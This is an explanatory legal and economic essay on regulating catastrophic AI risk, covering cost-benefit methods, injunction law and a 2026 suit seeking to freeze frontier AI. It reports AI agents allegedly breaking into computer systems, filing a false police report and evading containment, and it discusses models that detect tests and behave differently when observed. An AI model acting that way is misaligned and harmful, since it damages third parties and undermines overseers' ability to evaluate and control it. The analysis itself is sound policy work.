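A judge or agency can ask the developer how often the model recognised that it was being tested, how the developer measured this, and whether the model behaved differently when it did. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of any mention is only weak evidence that it didn't. Researchers can sometimes reduce a model's internal signs of recognition and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Records of ordinary use are also valuable because they contain fewer cues that the model is being tested, but they include few of the rare situations that matter most.

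If these answers are unsatisfactory, the developer can still make a narrower case that assumes the model might misbehave. The developer could deny the model access to important systems, require people to approve consequential actions, and use monitoring that the model does not maintain. Outside experts could then check those restrictions without having to predict how the model would act if unrestricted. If the developer insists on broad access based only on test results, neither side has proved its case, and the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

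## Weighing probability against severity in an agency decision

An agency that has examined the forecasts and the developer's safety argument will usually have a range of probabilities, a rough idea of how bad the harm could be, and a precaution that costs money. It then has to decide whether the precaution is worth the cost, unless its statute already answers that question. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), for instance, the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act bars EPA from considering cost when it sets national air quality standards. More often, Congress tells an agency to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable" and leaves the weighing to the agency.

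### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo. The man in charge of the barge might have saved it, but he had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand held the barge's owner partly responsible. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Under this test, an owner is negligent if he fails to take a precaution when B is less than P × L.

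Multiplying the probability of a harm (P) by the size of the loss (L) gives the expected loss, which is the average loss over many repetitions. If a barge has a 1% chance of sinking on a given day and would cost $50,000 to replace, the expected loss is $500. An owner who could prevent the accident by paying a man $30 to stay aboard should pay him. Few precautions remove the whole risk, so the owner should compare the cost of a precaution with how much it reduces the expected loss.

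The Hand formula works for barges because they sink often enough to count, they have a market price, and an owner of many barges can cover one loss with the money saved on the others. None of this is true of human extinction. The formula also puts no limit on the size of the loss. A one-in-a-billion yearly chance of losing $10 trillion has an expected loss of $10,000 a year. If a claimant persuades the agency to value the same event at a billion billion dollars, the expected loss rises to $1 billion a year, with no new evidence about the probability.

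### Posner's price for extinction

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leader of the economic analysis of law, applied this kind of reasoning to risks that could end the world. According to *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), Posner argued that asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism all deserved more attention, and that governments could usefully assess them with one simple framework based on cost-benefit analysis.

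That framework requires a dollar value for extinction. A hostile review from the Mises Institute reports that Posner used $600 trillion, and calls the figure an unintentional reductio ad absurdum. It is about $94,000 for each of the 6.4 billion people alive in 2004. US agencies typically value a prevented death at around $13 million. At that rate, the deaths of today's eight billion people would be valued at more than $100 quadrillion, over 170 times Posner's figure. Counting everyone who might otherwise have been born could raise the total almost without limit.

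Posner's figure of $600 trillion is still useful as a deliberately low estimate of the cost of extinction. Using that estimate, a one-in-10-million yearly chance of extinction has an expected cost of $60 million a year, which is enough to matter in a decision about an accelerator. If the low estimate is enough to justify a precaution, there is no need to debate higher ones.

Asking people what they would pay to avoid the risk does not solve the problem. The Harvard Crimson quotes Posner as writing that people have such difficulty with minuscule probabilities that they would ignore the risk and demand no compensation for bearing it. In the same article, Gary Feldman, a Harvard physicist, replies that the method does not help when the risk is as close to zero as it is for strangelets. But an argument that a risk is close to zero can be wrong, so Feldman's reply is better read as a warning against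 inventing a probability than as a reason not to weigh probability against severity.

In a review, Parson criticizes the claim that one approach suits all four risks. The risks do differ in how much anyone can measure. Astronomers can count craters and track asteroids, but there is no similar count for accelerator or AI disasters.

### Weitzman's extreme tails

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman found a deeper problem with expected loss. Analysts do not know the structure of the system that produces the risk, and learning from limited data does not remove this uncertainty. The effect is to "fatten" the tail of the probability distribution, so that extreme outcomes remain more likely than a bell curve would suggest.

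How much the most extreme losses add to the expected loss depends on how fast the probability falls as the loss grows. Suppose that losses around a certain size contribute $1 billion to the expected loss, and that each tenfold increase in the loss makes the event 20 times less likely. Losses ten times larger then contribute $500 million, losses a hundred times larger contribute $250 million, and the total never exceeds $2 billion. But if each tenfold increase makes the event only five times less likely, the contribution doubles at each step. The first ten contributions add up to more than $1 trillion, and the total grows without limit as larger losses are included.

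Weitzman's "dismal theorem", in which the expected loss is infinite, requires both a fat tail and an assumption that the harm to society has no upper limit as people's consumption approaches zero. Capping the harm makes the expected loss finite, but the answer may then depend mostly on where the analyst sets the cap.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and on people's preferences. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* reports his example in which the theorem implies that the world would pay $10 trillion to avoid a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. Paying that much would mean valuing the loss at a trillion trillion dollars, more than eight billion years of the world's current output. The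 article put actual spending on finding and tracking dangerous asteroids at perhaps $4 million a year.

Nordhaus argues persuasively that nobody behaves as the theorem implies. But what people spend is weaker evidence of what they *should* spend, particularly if Posner was right that they ignore tiny probabilities. NASA has since spent more than $300 million on a mission to test whether it could deflect an asteroid, which is still far less than $10 trillion.

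Agencies also tend to consider one catastrophe at a time. According to the American Economic Association's summary of a paper by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, this can go wrong because each possible catastrophe is a background risk that affects how much society would pay to avoid the others. If ten agencies each justified a precaution costing 8% of national income, every analysis might look sound on its own, but together the precautions would cost 80% of national income.

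### Break-even analysis

An agency can avoid much of this difficulty by working backwards. Instead of estimating the probability and calculating whether the precaution is worthwhile, it calculates how high the probability would have to be. The result is the break-even probability:

Break-even probability = yearly cost of the precaution ÷ (loss × share of the risk removed)

Suppose a rule would cost AI developers $2 billion a year and remove a tenth of the risk of a $10 trillion loss. A tenth of $10 trillion is $1 trillion, and $2 billion divided by $1 trillion is 0.2%. The rule is therefore worth its cost if the yearly probability of the catastrophe, without the rule, is above 0.2%, or one in 500. The agency doesn't have to know whether the probability is 1% or 5%, because the rule is worth its cost in both cases.

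| Change to the example | Yearly cost | Loss | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | $10 trillion | 10% | 0.2% |
| Cheaper rule | $500 million | $10 trillion | 10% | 0.05% |
| More expensive rule | $10 billion | $10 trillion | 10% | 1% |
| Smaller loss | $2 billion | $1 trillion | 10% | 2% |
| Larger loss | $2 billion | $100 trillion | 10% | 0.02% |
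| Less effective rule | $2 billion | $10 trillion | 1% | 2% |
| More effective rule | $2 billion | $10 trillion | 50% | 0.04% |
| Expensive, ineffective rule against a smaller loss | $10 billion | $1 trillion | 1% | 100% |

The estimate of how much of the risk a rule would remove is usually the least well supported, because few people have measured how well any AI safeguard works. Claimants and developers argue at length about the size of the catastrophe, but if a rule removes 1% of the risk instead of 10%, the catastrophe must be ten times as likely to justify the same cost. Errors in the estimates also multiply. If the cost, the loss and the share of risk removed could each be half or twice the stated figure, the break-even probability could range from 0.025% to 1.6%.

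Enormous losses remain a problem in break-even analysis because a large enough loss pushes the break-even probability towards zero. The agency can reduce this problem by using the smallest loss that would justify the rule. At $13 million a life, a $10 trillion loss represents about 770,000 deaths, which an engineered virus could cause without threatening humanity's survival. If a loss of that size justifies the rule, the agency can leave the dollar value of extinction out of the calculation.

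The agency still has to compare the evidence with the threshold, and the result can depend on how it summarises that evidence. Suppose it gives 90% weight to experts who put the yearly risk at 0.01%, and 10% weight to experts who put it at 3%. The average is about 0.31%, so the rule passes, although most of the weight is on a figure far below the 0.2% threshold. The average is the right number for calculating expected loss, and an agency that reports only the middle estimate discards the part of the distribution Weitzman worried about. But the agency has to defend the 10% weight with evidence, because the rule would fail without it.

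### How US agencies use the method

Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) introduces break-even analysis as a way to combine benefits that economists cannot price with costs that they can. Its main use for catastrophic harm has been in counterterrorism. The Department of Homeland Security can rarely estimate the chance of an attack, so its analysts describe an attack, estimate the damage, and calculate how often a rule would have to prevent one to justify its cost. If a rule costs $100 million a year and an attack would do $5 billion of damage, the rule has to prevent one attack every 50 years. In 2016, the Transportation Security Administration used this method for airport body scanners, and the Coast Guard used it for machines that read port workers' identity cards.

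The weakness of these analyses is that an official can declare almost any threshold plausible. In 2011, John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, used the same arithmetic to criticize the department. They calculated that the increase in American homeland security spending since 2001 would be worthwhile only if it stopped more than four attacks a day like the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010. An agency that gives a break-even figure therefore needs to explain why the evidence puts the true risk above or below it.

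The White House Office of Management and Budget provides federal guidance on these calculations in Circular A-4. The Biden administration rewrote the circular in 2023, but the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025) revoked the new version and restored the 2003 one. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, draws on his review comments in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* and still supports a revision, with some caveats.

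The 2003 Circular recommends break-even (or threshold) analysis when an agency can't quantify important benefits. For a rule with economic effects of $1 billion a year or more, it also calls for a formal analysis of the probabilities, so a break-even figure alone would not be enough for the $2 billion rule in the example.

The restored Circular also affects how much weight agencies give a distant catastrophe. Under it, agencies discount future effects at both 3% and 7% a year, whereas the 2023 version used a main rate of 2%. A dollar of loss 30 years from now counts as 55 cents today at 2%, 41 cents at 3% and 13 cents at 7%. If the developers had to spend the $2 billion now to reduce a risk that would arise 30 years later, the break-even probability would rise from 0.2% to 0.36% at the 2% rate, 0.49% at 3% and 1.5% at 7%. The choice of rate hardly matters for someone who expects the danger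 within a few years.

The 2025 order also requires an agency to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever it proposes a new one. It exempts regulations that concern a national security or homeland security function. A rule against AI-assisted bioweapons would probably qualify for the exemption, but a general rule on testing AI agents might not.

Another executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (May 2025), could cause more trouble. It allows agencies to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or where the scenarios are otherwise pertinent to the decision. The order cites a fisheries agency that lost in the D.C. Circuit after using a worst-case projection for right whales that it believed was very likely wrong.

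An opponent of an AI rule will quote that passage, but the agency can fairly answer that a statute about catastrophic risk makes unlikely catastrophes pertinent, and that stating the probability of a rare event does not present it as the expected outcome. The order also requires agencies to document uncertainty and be open about how likely their scenarios are, which a good break-even analysis does. Agency heads can decide how far the order applies to national security functions.

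### Three precautionary rules

Break-even analysis treats a dollar of expected loss from a catastrophe like any other dollar. Many people think governments should be more cautious, an idea usually called the "precautionary principle."

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, rejects the strongest form of the precautionary principle. He argues that if governments had to avoid every action that might cause serious harm, they could neither regulate nor refrain from regulating, because both carry risks. He defends a narrower rule for catastrophes. When officials can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, they may choose the option with the least bad worst case, as long as it is much better than the worst cases of the other options and the precaution does not cost too much.

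Sunstein compares a precaution against irreversible harm to buying an option, which means paying now to keep a choice open. Suppose that delaying a model's release for three months to test it costs $1 billion, and there is a 2% chance that the tests will reveal a flaw whose expected harm is $200 billion. The delay is worthwhile only if the developer would act on the result. In that case, it avoids $4 billion of harm on average, so it is worth the cost even though the tests will probably find nothing.

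His worst-case rule helps less when both options could end in disaster, because the agency would then have to compare the evidence for each disaster, which means judging probabilities again.

In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic fed to animals to make them grow faster. The EU had banned it because bacteria might become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria in humans, although its own scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk. The court held that authorities may not take precautions against a purely hypothetical risk, but need not wait until the reality and seriousness of the danger are fully apparent. They must obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, and if they depart from their advisers' conclusion, they must give reasons of at least equal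 scientific quality. Politicians may then decide how much risk society should accept, but they may not insist on zero risk.

A European official could use *Pfizer* to justify restricting an AI model before anyone had been hurt if good laboratory evidence supported the restriction, but would lose in court if the only support were a hypothetical scenario.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a different approach in 1978, in a case about a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. The law allowed a licence only if the operator took the precautions required by the current state of science and technology. The court held that this was constitutional. Legislators did not have to exclude every conceivable danger, because then the state could license hardly any technology. But scientists had to be able to rule out harm for practical purposes, and if the necessary protection was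 not yet technically possible, the authorities had to refuse the licence. Whatever uncertainty remained beyond the limits of human reason was a "residual risk" that all citizens had to bear. (The reactor was finished but never went into operation, and the site is now an amusement park.)

These tests can give very different results. Suppose good evidence supports a yearly risk of 0.05% in the earlier example. The agency's rule fails the break-even test, because the risk is below the 0.2% threshold. Sunstein's worst-case rule does not apply, because the agency has a probability. Under *Pfizer*, the EU could act if its political institutions considered the risk unacceptable and the measure proportionate. Under the Kalkar test, the authorities would probably have to refuse a licence regardless of the benefits lost, because a one-in-2,000 yearly chance of mass death is hard to describe as ruled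 out for practical purposes. The Kalkar test is attractive for something as dangerous as a reactor, but it depends on scientists agreeing on what would make the technology safe, and there is no such agreement about AI.

### Risks that the precaution creates

A restriction on AI can also lead to deaths, by delaying a medicine or leaving software flaws unfixed for attackers to find. In *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. NHTSA* (1992), the D.C. Circuit dealt with a similar trade-off in car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had refused to relax a fuel economy standard, and the challengers argued that manufacturers would meet it by making smaller cars, in which more people would die. The court sent the decision back because the agency had not honestly faced that possibility. The agency could have kept the standard if it had acknowledged the deaths and explained why saving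 fuel was worth them.

Lost benefits count as costs. If the $2 billion rule also deprived the public of $3 billion a year in useful services, its cost would be $5 billion and the break-even probability would rise to 0.5%. Side benefits reduce the cost. If better security at the laboratories also prevented $500 million of ordinary theft each year, the rule's net cost would fall from the original $2 billion to $1.5 billion and the break-even probability would fall to 0.15%.

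A rule removes less risk if it drives customers to less careful developers. Suppose the rule removes 10% of the total risk at the companies it covers, but some of their customers move to a less careful foreign developer, which adds back 4%. The net reduction is 6%, and the break-even probability rises from 0.2% to 0.33%. Counting the lost services as well raises it to 0.83%. If the shift added back 10% or more, the rule would not reduce the total risk, so no probability could justify it.

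Developers often argue that restricting their model would let a foreign company take over the market. This is also a forecast, usually from someone with money at stake, and an agency should demand the same quality of evidence for it as for the catastrophe. The evidence should address how many customers would switch and whether the rival's model could do what the restricted one does. The agency may also be able to reduce the shift by covering every model sold in the country, wherever its developer is based.

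### How a court reviews the decision

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court voted 8-0 to uphold a very optimistic assumption about nuclear waste. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that waste in permanent storage would release no radioactivity, although nobody had built a permanent storage facility. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. She noted that the commission had disclosed the uncertainty, used the assumption for a limited purpose, and balanced it with pessimistic assumptions elsewhere.

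*Baltimore Gas* is therefore good authority for deferring to an agency that carefully estimates AI risk, whether the estimate is high or low. An agency has a weaker claim to that deference if it hides its doubts or makes every doubtful assumption in the same direction.

Eighteen days later the Court decided *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because manufacturers planned to install belts that owners could easily detach. The Court held unanimously that the cancellation was arbitrary because the agency had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. Justice Byron White wrote that an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts to its choice. It may not ignore an important aspect of the problem, offer an explanation that contradicts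 the evidence, or justify a decision merely by citing "substantial uncertainty".

That last point is important for AI because an official can truthfully say "the risk is uncertain" in support of any decision. *State Farm* also applies when an agency repeals a safety rule, so a new administration can't drop an AI rule just by calling the danger speculative.

The Court applied this kind of review strictly in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). EPA had written an air pollution plan for 23 states, and lower courts blocked parts of it in about half of them. The Supreme Court suspended the plan because EPA had probably not adequately answered commenters who asked whether its reasoning still held with fewer states. An agency regulating AI should expect the same question about the developers it regulates. If a rule's benefits depend on covering six companies, the record should show how the calculation changes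 if a court exempts two of them.

Courts do not defer to agencies on what a statute means. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* (1984), under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now have to find the best reading themselves, though they may consider the agency's view. If Congress gave the agency discretion, with a word such as "appropriate", the judge decides how far the discretion extends and whether the agency used it reasonably. The Court confirmed in *Seven County* that judges still defer to agencies on factual and technical judgments.

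Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a judge would decide whether "imminent" describes the attack or the risk of one. The Secretary of Commerce would decide whether the evidence supports a risk of 0.5%, and the judge would review only whether that conclusion was reasonable. A developer will therefore try to present its objections as questions of law, and the agency will try to present them as questions of fact.

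*Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (Graham and Noe, 2026) argues that *Loper Bright* makes cost-benefit analysis practically compulsory. The opinion twice cites *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), which held that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good. The paper also cites rulings from Texas and the Fifth Circuit that struck down regulations whose benefits did not bear a reasonable relation to their costs. Graham and Noe both worked in the White House office that reviews these analyses, and they acknowledge that they may be biased. Their conclusion goes further than the Supreme Court has, because *Michigan* did not require a formal analysis with a dollar value for every effect. An agency should still do the analysis if it wants its rule to survive in court, because some judges already expect it.

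Graham and Noe also mention the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political importance. An agency that tried to halt frontier AI under an old consumer protection statute would probably lose in court for that reason, even if it had weighed probability against severity correctly.

### What the record must contain

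A court judges an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision, so the government's lawyers can't add a missing calculation later. For a rule against catastrophic AI harm, the record should contain:

- the statutory words that set the risk threshold, the agency's reading of them, and whether they allow it to consider cost. Where the threshold is "significant risk", the Benzene case requires a separate finding that the risk is significant, even if the rule passes a break-even test;
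- a description of the harm specific enough to have a date and a size, with the evidence for each step leading to it;
- the range of probabilities that the evidence supports, how the agency weighted the estimates, and the strongest opposing view. If the agency relies on a very low figure, it should also say how likely the argument behind that figure is to be wrong;
- the loss it assumed, including the value of a life, and whether the result depends on putting a price on extinction;
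- the evidence that the rule would remove the claimed share of the risk;
- the cost of complying, the benefits that the public would lose, and any shift to developers that the rule does not reach;
- the break-even probability, how far it moves when each input changes, and the reasons for placing the actual risk above or below it;
- the alternatives, including a cheaper rule and no rule, and why the agency rejected them;
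- answers to the significant public comments, particularly those that attack the weakest number;
- a date for reviewing the rule, and the test results or incidents that would lead the agency to tighten or repeal it sooner.

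## Choosing a court order while the risk is disputed

An agency may have a year or more to build a record like that. A judge asked to restrain an AI developer may have to rule within weeks, before either side has seen most of the other's evidence. The judge could mistakenly stop a safe model or leave a dangerous one running, and the law on injunctions determines how much weight to give each risk.

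### The federal test

The leading case on preliminary injunctions, the orders that restrain a party until a case is decided, is *Winter v. NRDC* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to limit the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, because sonar can injure whales and dolphins. The Supreme Court held that a claimant must show four things:

1. It is likely to win the case.
2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
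3. The balance of hardships favours it.
4. The order is in the public interest.

The Ninth Circuit had required a claimant with a strong case to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. Chief Justice John Roberts called that standard too lenient. The Supreme Court lifted the two restrictions the Navy had challenged and added that the need for realistic training would outweigh even a proven injury to the wildlife.

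The *Winter* test is a poor fit for a 2% risk of disaster because it requires harm to be likely. Under a literal reading, a judge must refuse an order when there is a 2% chance of a million deaths but may grant one when there is a 60% chance of losing a wetland. A claimant could reasonably argue that exposure to the risk is itself the harm, and that the exposure is certain, but this is hard to reconcile with the Court's refusal to accept a mere possibility of harm.

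A safer approach is to rely on a smaller harm that is likely, such as another break-in by an AI agent. The claimant may then get an order, but it should be limited to preventing break-ins. If a judge finds that a company tests its agents carelessly, that is a reason to make the company isolate the tests, but it doesn't justify stopping the company from building better models.

The relevant period also ends at judgment. A danger that experts expect in the 2030s is a poor reason for a preliminary order in a case that should finish in 2028, unless the developer could do something irreversible before the case ends.

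### Sliding scales

Some federal courts let a strong showing on one point make up for a weak one on another. Since 2011 the Ninth Circuit has allowed an injunction where the claimant raises only "serious questions" about the merits, if the balance of hardships tips sharply in the claimant's favour. But the claimant must still show that irreparable harm is likely, so this test helps when the legal theory is doubtful but not when the claimed risk of harm is only 2%. The Fourth Circuit rejects this approach and requires the claimant to prove each point separately.

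Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Winter*, described a more useful scale, under which courts had sometimes granted relief on a lower likelihood of harm when the claimant was very likely to win. She did not think the majority had ended the practice. The Seventh Circuit came close to this approach in 2011, when five states sought an order closing shipping locks near Chicago to keep invasive carp out of the Great Lakes. The court treated a non-trivial chance of invasion as enough harm to consider, but refused the order because closing the locks would be expensive and government agencies were already working on the problem.

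Richard Posner, whose price for extinction came up in the discussion of cost-benefit analysis, had reduced the scale to a formula as a Seventh Circuit judge in 1986. The judge should grant the injunction if:

Chance that the claimant wins at trial × harm from wrongly refusing the order > chance that the defendant wins × harm from wrongly granting it

Suppose the claimant has a 30% chance of winning, and there is a 2% chance before trial of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected loss is $200 billion. If the order would remove half the risk, wrongly refusing it costs $100 billion on average. Multiplying by the 30% chance that the claimant wins gives an expected cost of refusing of $30 billion. If the order would cost the developer $30 billion, multiplying by the 70% chance that the claimant loses gives an expected cost of granting of $21 billion, so the judge should grant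 it. If the order would remove only a tenth of the risk, the expected cost of refusing falls to $6 billion and the judge should refuse. As in break-even analysis, the result depends heavily on how well the order would work.

### California's test

California judges consider both how likely the claimant is to win and how the harm to the claimant without an order compares with the harm to the defendant with one. In *Butt v. State of California* (1992), the state's Supreme Court held that the more a claimant shows on one, the less it has to show on the other. The claimant must still have some possibility of winning, however bad the threatened harm.

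This test suits a rare catastrophe better than *Winter* does, because a judge comparing the harms can consider severity without first finding that the catastrophe is likely. The claimant must still prove the risk, and California courts refuse injunctions based only on fear of what might happen.

A claimant who wins a preliminary injunction in California normally has to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong, though public officials are exempt. If the order stopped several large companies from developing new models, the bond could be more than any nonprofit could raise.

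### Fibres in Lake Superior

Courts have ordered companies to stop dangerous activities without proof that anyone would be hurt. From the mid-1950s, Reserve Mining crushed low-grade iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and dumped about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior. In 1973 scientists found fibres resembling asbestos in the drinking water of Duluth, farther down the shore. The plant also released fibres into the air.

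Workers who inhaled asbestos often developed cancer, but usually 20 years or more after exposure, and the plant had not been open that long. Nobody knew whether the much smaller amounts in Silver Bay's air were dangerous, or whether swallowing the fibres was harmful. Irving Selikoff, a leading asbestos researcher, testified for the government about the danger. A study of tissue from dead Duluth residents found almost no fibres. The court's neutral expert, Arnold Brown of the Mayo Clinic, said that as a scientist he could not predict cancers from this evidence, but as a physician he wanted a known carcinogen removed if possible.

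The trial judge, Miles Lord, ordered the discharges to stop at once in April 1974, which closed the plant. An appeals panel let it reopen two days later. In March 1975 the full Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and neighbouring states, held in *Reserve Mining v. EPA* that harm was not more likely than not. But the evidence supported a "reasonable medical concern", and the water pollution statute covered discharges "endangering" health, so the court could order the company to end them. It refused to close the plant immediately, since the danger was uncertain and about 3,000 people worked there. Its orders differed for air and water:

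- Reserve had to bring the fibres in the air down promptly, to about the level in an ordinary city such as St. Paul.
- It had a reasonable time to stop dumping in the lake and move its waste to a site on land.
- If Minnesota finally refused every site acceptable to the company, Reserve had one more year to phase out the plant.

The court set the faster deadline for inhaled asbestos, where the evidence was stronger because doctors knew it caused cancer. That is a good model for an AI order. A judge could require a developer to fix its test environments within days while giving it months to answer a less certain claim about future models. The order's weakness was that it gave Reserve a "reasonable time" to stop dumping in the lake, which let the dumping continue until 1980. Cancer studies in Duluth over those years found no clear effect from the water, so the delay may have done no harm, but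 the judges could not have known that.

### A chemical landfill in Illinois

SCA Services buried toxic waste, including PCBs, in clay trenches at a site partly inside the village of Wilsonville, Illinois, and above an abandoned coal mine. The state's environmental agency had given the company a permit. The village sued in 1977.

At a 104-day trial, a geological engineer testified for the village that the mine would subside and crack the trenches, letting chemicals reach the groundwater. A biochemist testified that leaking chemicals could mix and cause fires or explosions. SCA's experts replied that the landfill was among the best designed in the country and that subsidence would do little damage. The judge believed the village's experts and ordered SCA to close the site permanently, dig up and remove all the toxic waste and contaminated soil, and restore the land.

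The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the whole order in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). The majority found a serious injury highly probable and held that a court need not wait for it to happen. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought this test required too high a probability. If the possible harm is severe, he wrote, "a lesser possibility of it occurring should be required", and if the harm is mild, a greater possibility should be. Otherwise, he warned, a company could continue an extremely hazardous activity until it had driven a whole community "to the brink of certain disaster".

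Geologists who studied the site afterwards found that some chemicals had moved through the soil much faster than predicted. SCA's permit and its experts' confidence had both depended on that prediction.

Ryan's opinion is probably the best American authority for an injunction against a low-probability AI catastrophe. But it is one judge's concurrence from another state, and the village would have won without it. The order to close the landfill was also modest in one respect, because SCA could take the waste to a safer site. A general freeze would leave an AI developer with no comparable alternative.

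### The San Francisco suit

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a California court for a much broader order than either of these. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

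- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves;
- trying to build AGI or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced models that carry a risk of catastrophe;
- deploying models that break into other people's computers;
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain.

Their evidence is mostly past incidents and the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint alleges that, besides the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The warnings include a Google DeepMind paper which, according to the complaint, described harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

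The plaintiffs are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful" and "unfair" business practices. They argue that the companies have created a public nuisance, meaning harm to public health or enjoyment (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They also say they had to divert resources from other work, and will use this to try to establish standing under California law (ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

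The nonprofits want two orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar each defendant from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one it had on the day of filing. The other would bar the defendants from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. On 13 November, Bot Mutiny found no filed response or ruling. Defendants in California have 30 days after service of the complaint to respond, so the first responses were due in mid-December at the earliest.

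### Have the companies broken the law?

The hacking claim is the strongest, because breaking into a computer is already illegal. The developers will answer that computer crime laws generally require a person to act knowingly, and that they never told the agents to attack anyone. The plaintiffs' best reply is that this defense weakens as incidents repeat, because a company that has seen its agents break out many times and keeps running them the same way knows roughly what will happen.

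The claim needs evidence about each defendant. For the four incidents above, the complaint cites news reports about OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google, Meta and SpaceX will argue that a rival's failure does not justify an order against them.

The plaintiffs use nuisance law to extend their case from hacking to catastrophe. In 2017 a California appeals court applied nuisance law to a product when it held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes despite knowing it was hazardous. But that harm had already happened. Courts also disagree about whether nuisance law covers products. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court reversed a nuisance judgment over opioids because it thought the doctrine did not cover the sale of lawful products. For future harm, the plaintiffs can cite *Wilsonville* and *Reserve Mining*, although neither binds a California judge.

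Hetzscholdt, who writes a newsletter on AI, finds the plaintiffs' evidence of control problems more persuasive than their case for this injunction. He objects that they treat an incomplete understanding of AI models as an inability to control them. He points out that engineers also manage aircraft and medicines that they cannot predict perfectly. But regulators require extensive testing before either is sold, so the comparison helps the developers less than it seems to.

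### Should a judge or a legislature decide?

The developers' best argument is probably that lawmakers should make this decision. California's legislature has considered catastrophic AI risk at length and, in SB 53, chose to require disclosure. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the state's Supreme Court held that judges may not use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid what the legislature has decided to permit. California courts can also decline a claim under that law if it would require them to decide complex economic policy. One appeals court did so in 2001 rather than supervise how health insurers share financial risk with doctors. A freeze on frontier AI would affect national security, medicine and much of the stock market, but a trial judge hears only from the parties and any outsiders the court lets in.

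The plaintiffs can reply that *Cel-Tech* distinguished between failing to prohibit an activity and permitting it. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks, but it does not license them to build whatever the frameworks describe. Judges also stopped nuisances for centuries before environmental agencies existed. In 2011, the US Supreme Court refused to let states use federal nuisance law to cap power companies' greenhouse emissions, on the ground that Congress had given that job to EPA. By contrast, no American agency is responsible for deciding whether a frontier model is too dangerous to build.

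The plaintiffs' argument that the court may hear the case is the stronger one, since a judge is competent to decide whether a company contained its agents properly and to order it to do so. But the developers have the better argument against a general freeze, which would decide how capable AI should become, for everyone and indefinitely. Voters should be able to reverse that decision.

The wording of the first request is also a problem, because an injunction has to tell the defendant clearly what it may not do, and "more capable" has no agreed measure. A new model might be better at mathematics, worse at biology and less likely to attack strangers. The order would also hold each company at its own level, which would preserve the leader's advantage, and it might let a company release a stronger model it had already built in private. It would not bind developers outside the case.

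The second request, about AI-run research, is narrower. It identifies a practice, and a company could comply by having people direct the work. A judge would still need evidence that the practice is dangerous, and a definition of "autonomously" that covers research in which an engineer approves each step without really reviewing it.

State officials have asked courts for orders with conditions attached. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, dated 1 June, makes ten claims, including one for public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. In September, Florida asked the court to let OpenAI develop new models only under outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in November, according to Claims Journal. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can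 ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Florida's condition is more practical because a company can hire an overseer, but nobody yet knows how to prove alignment.

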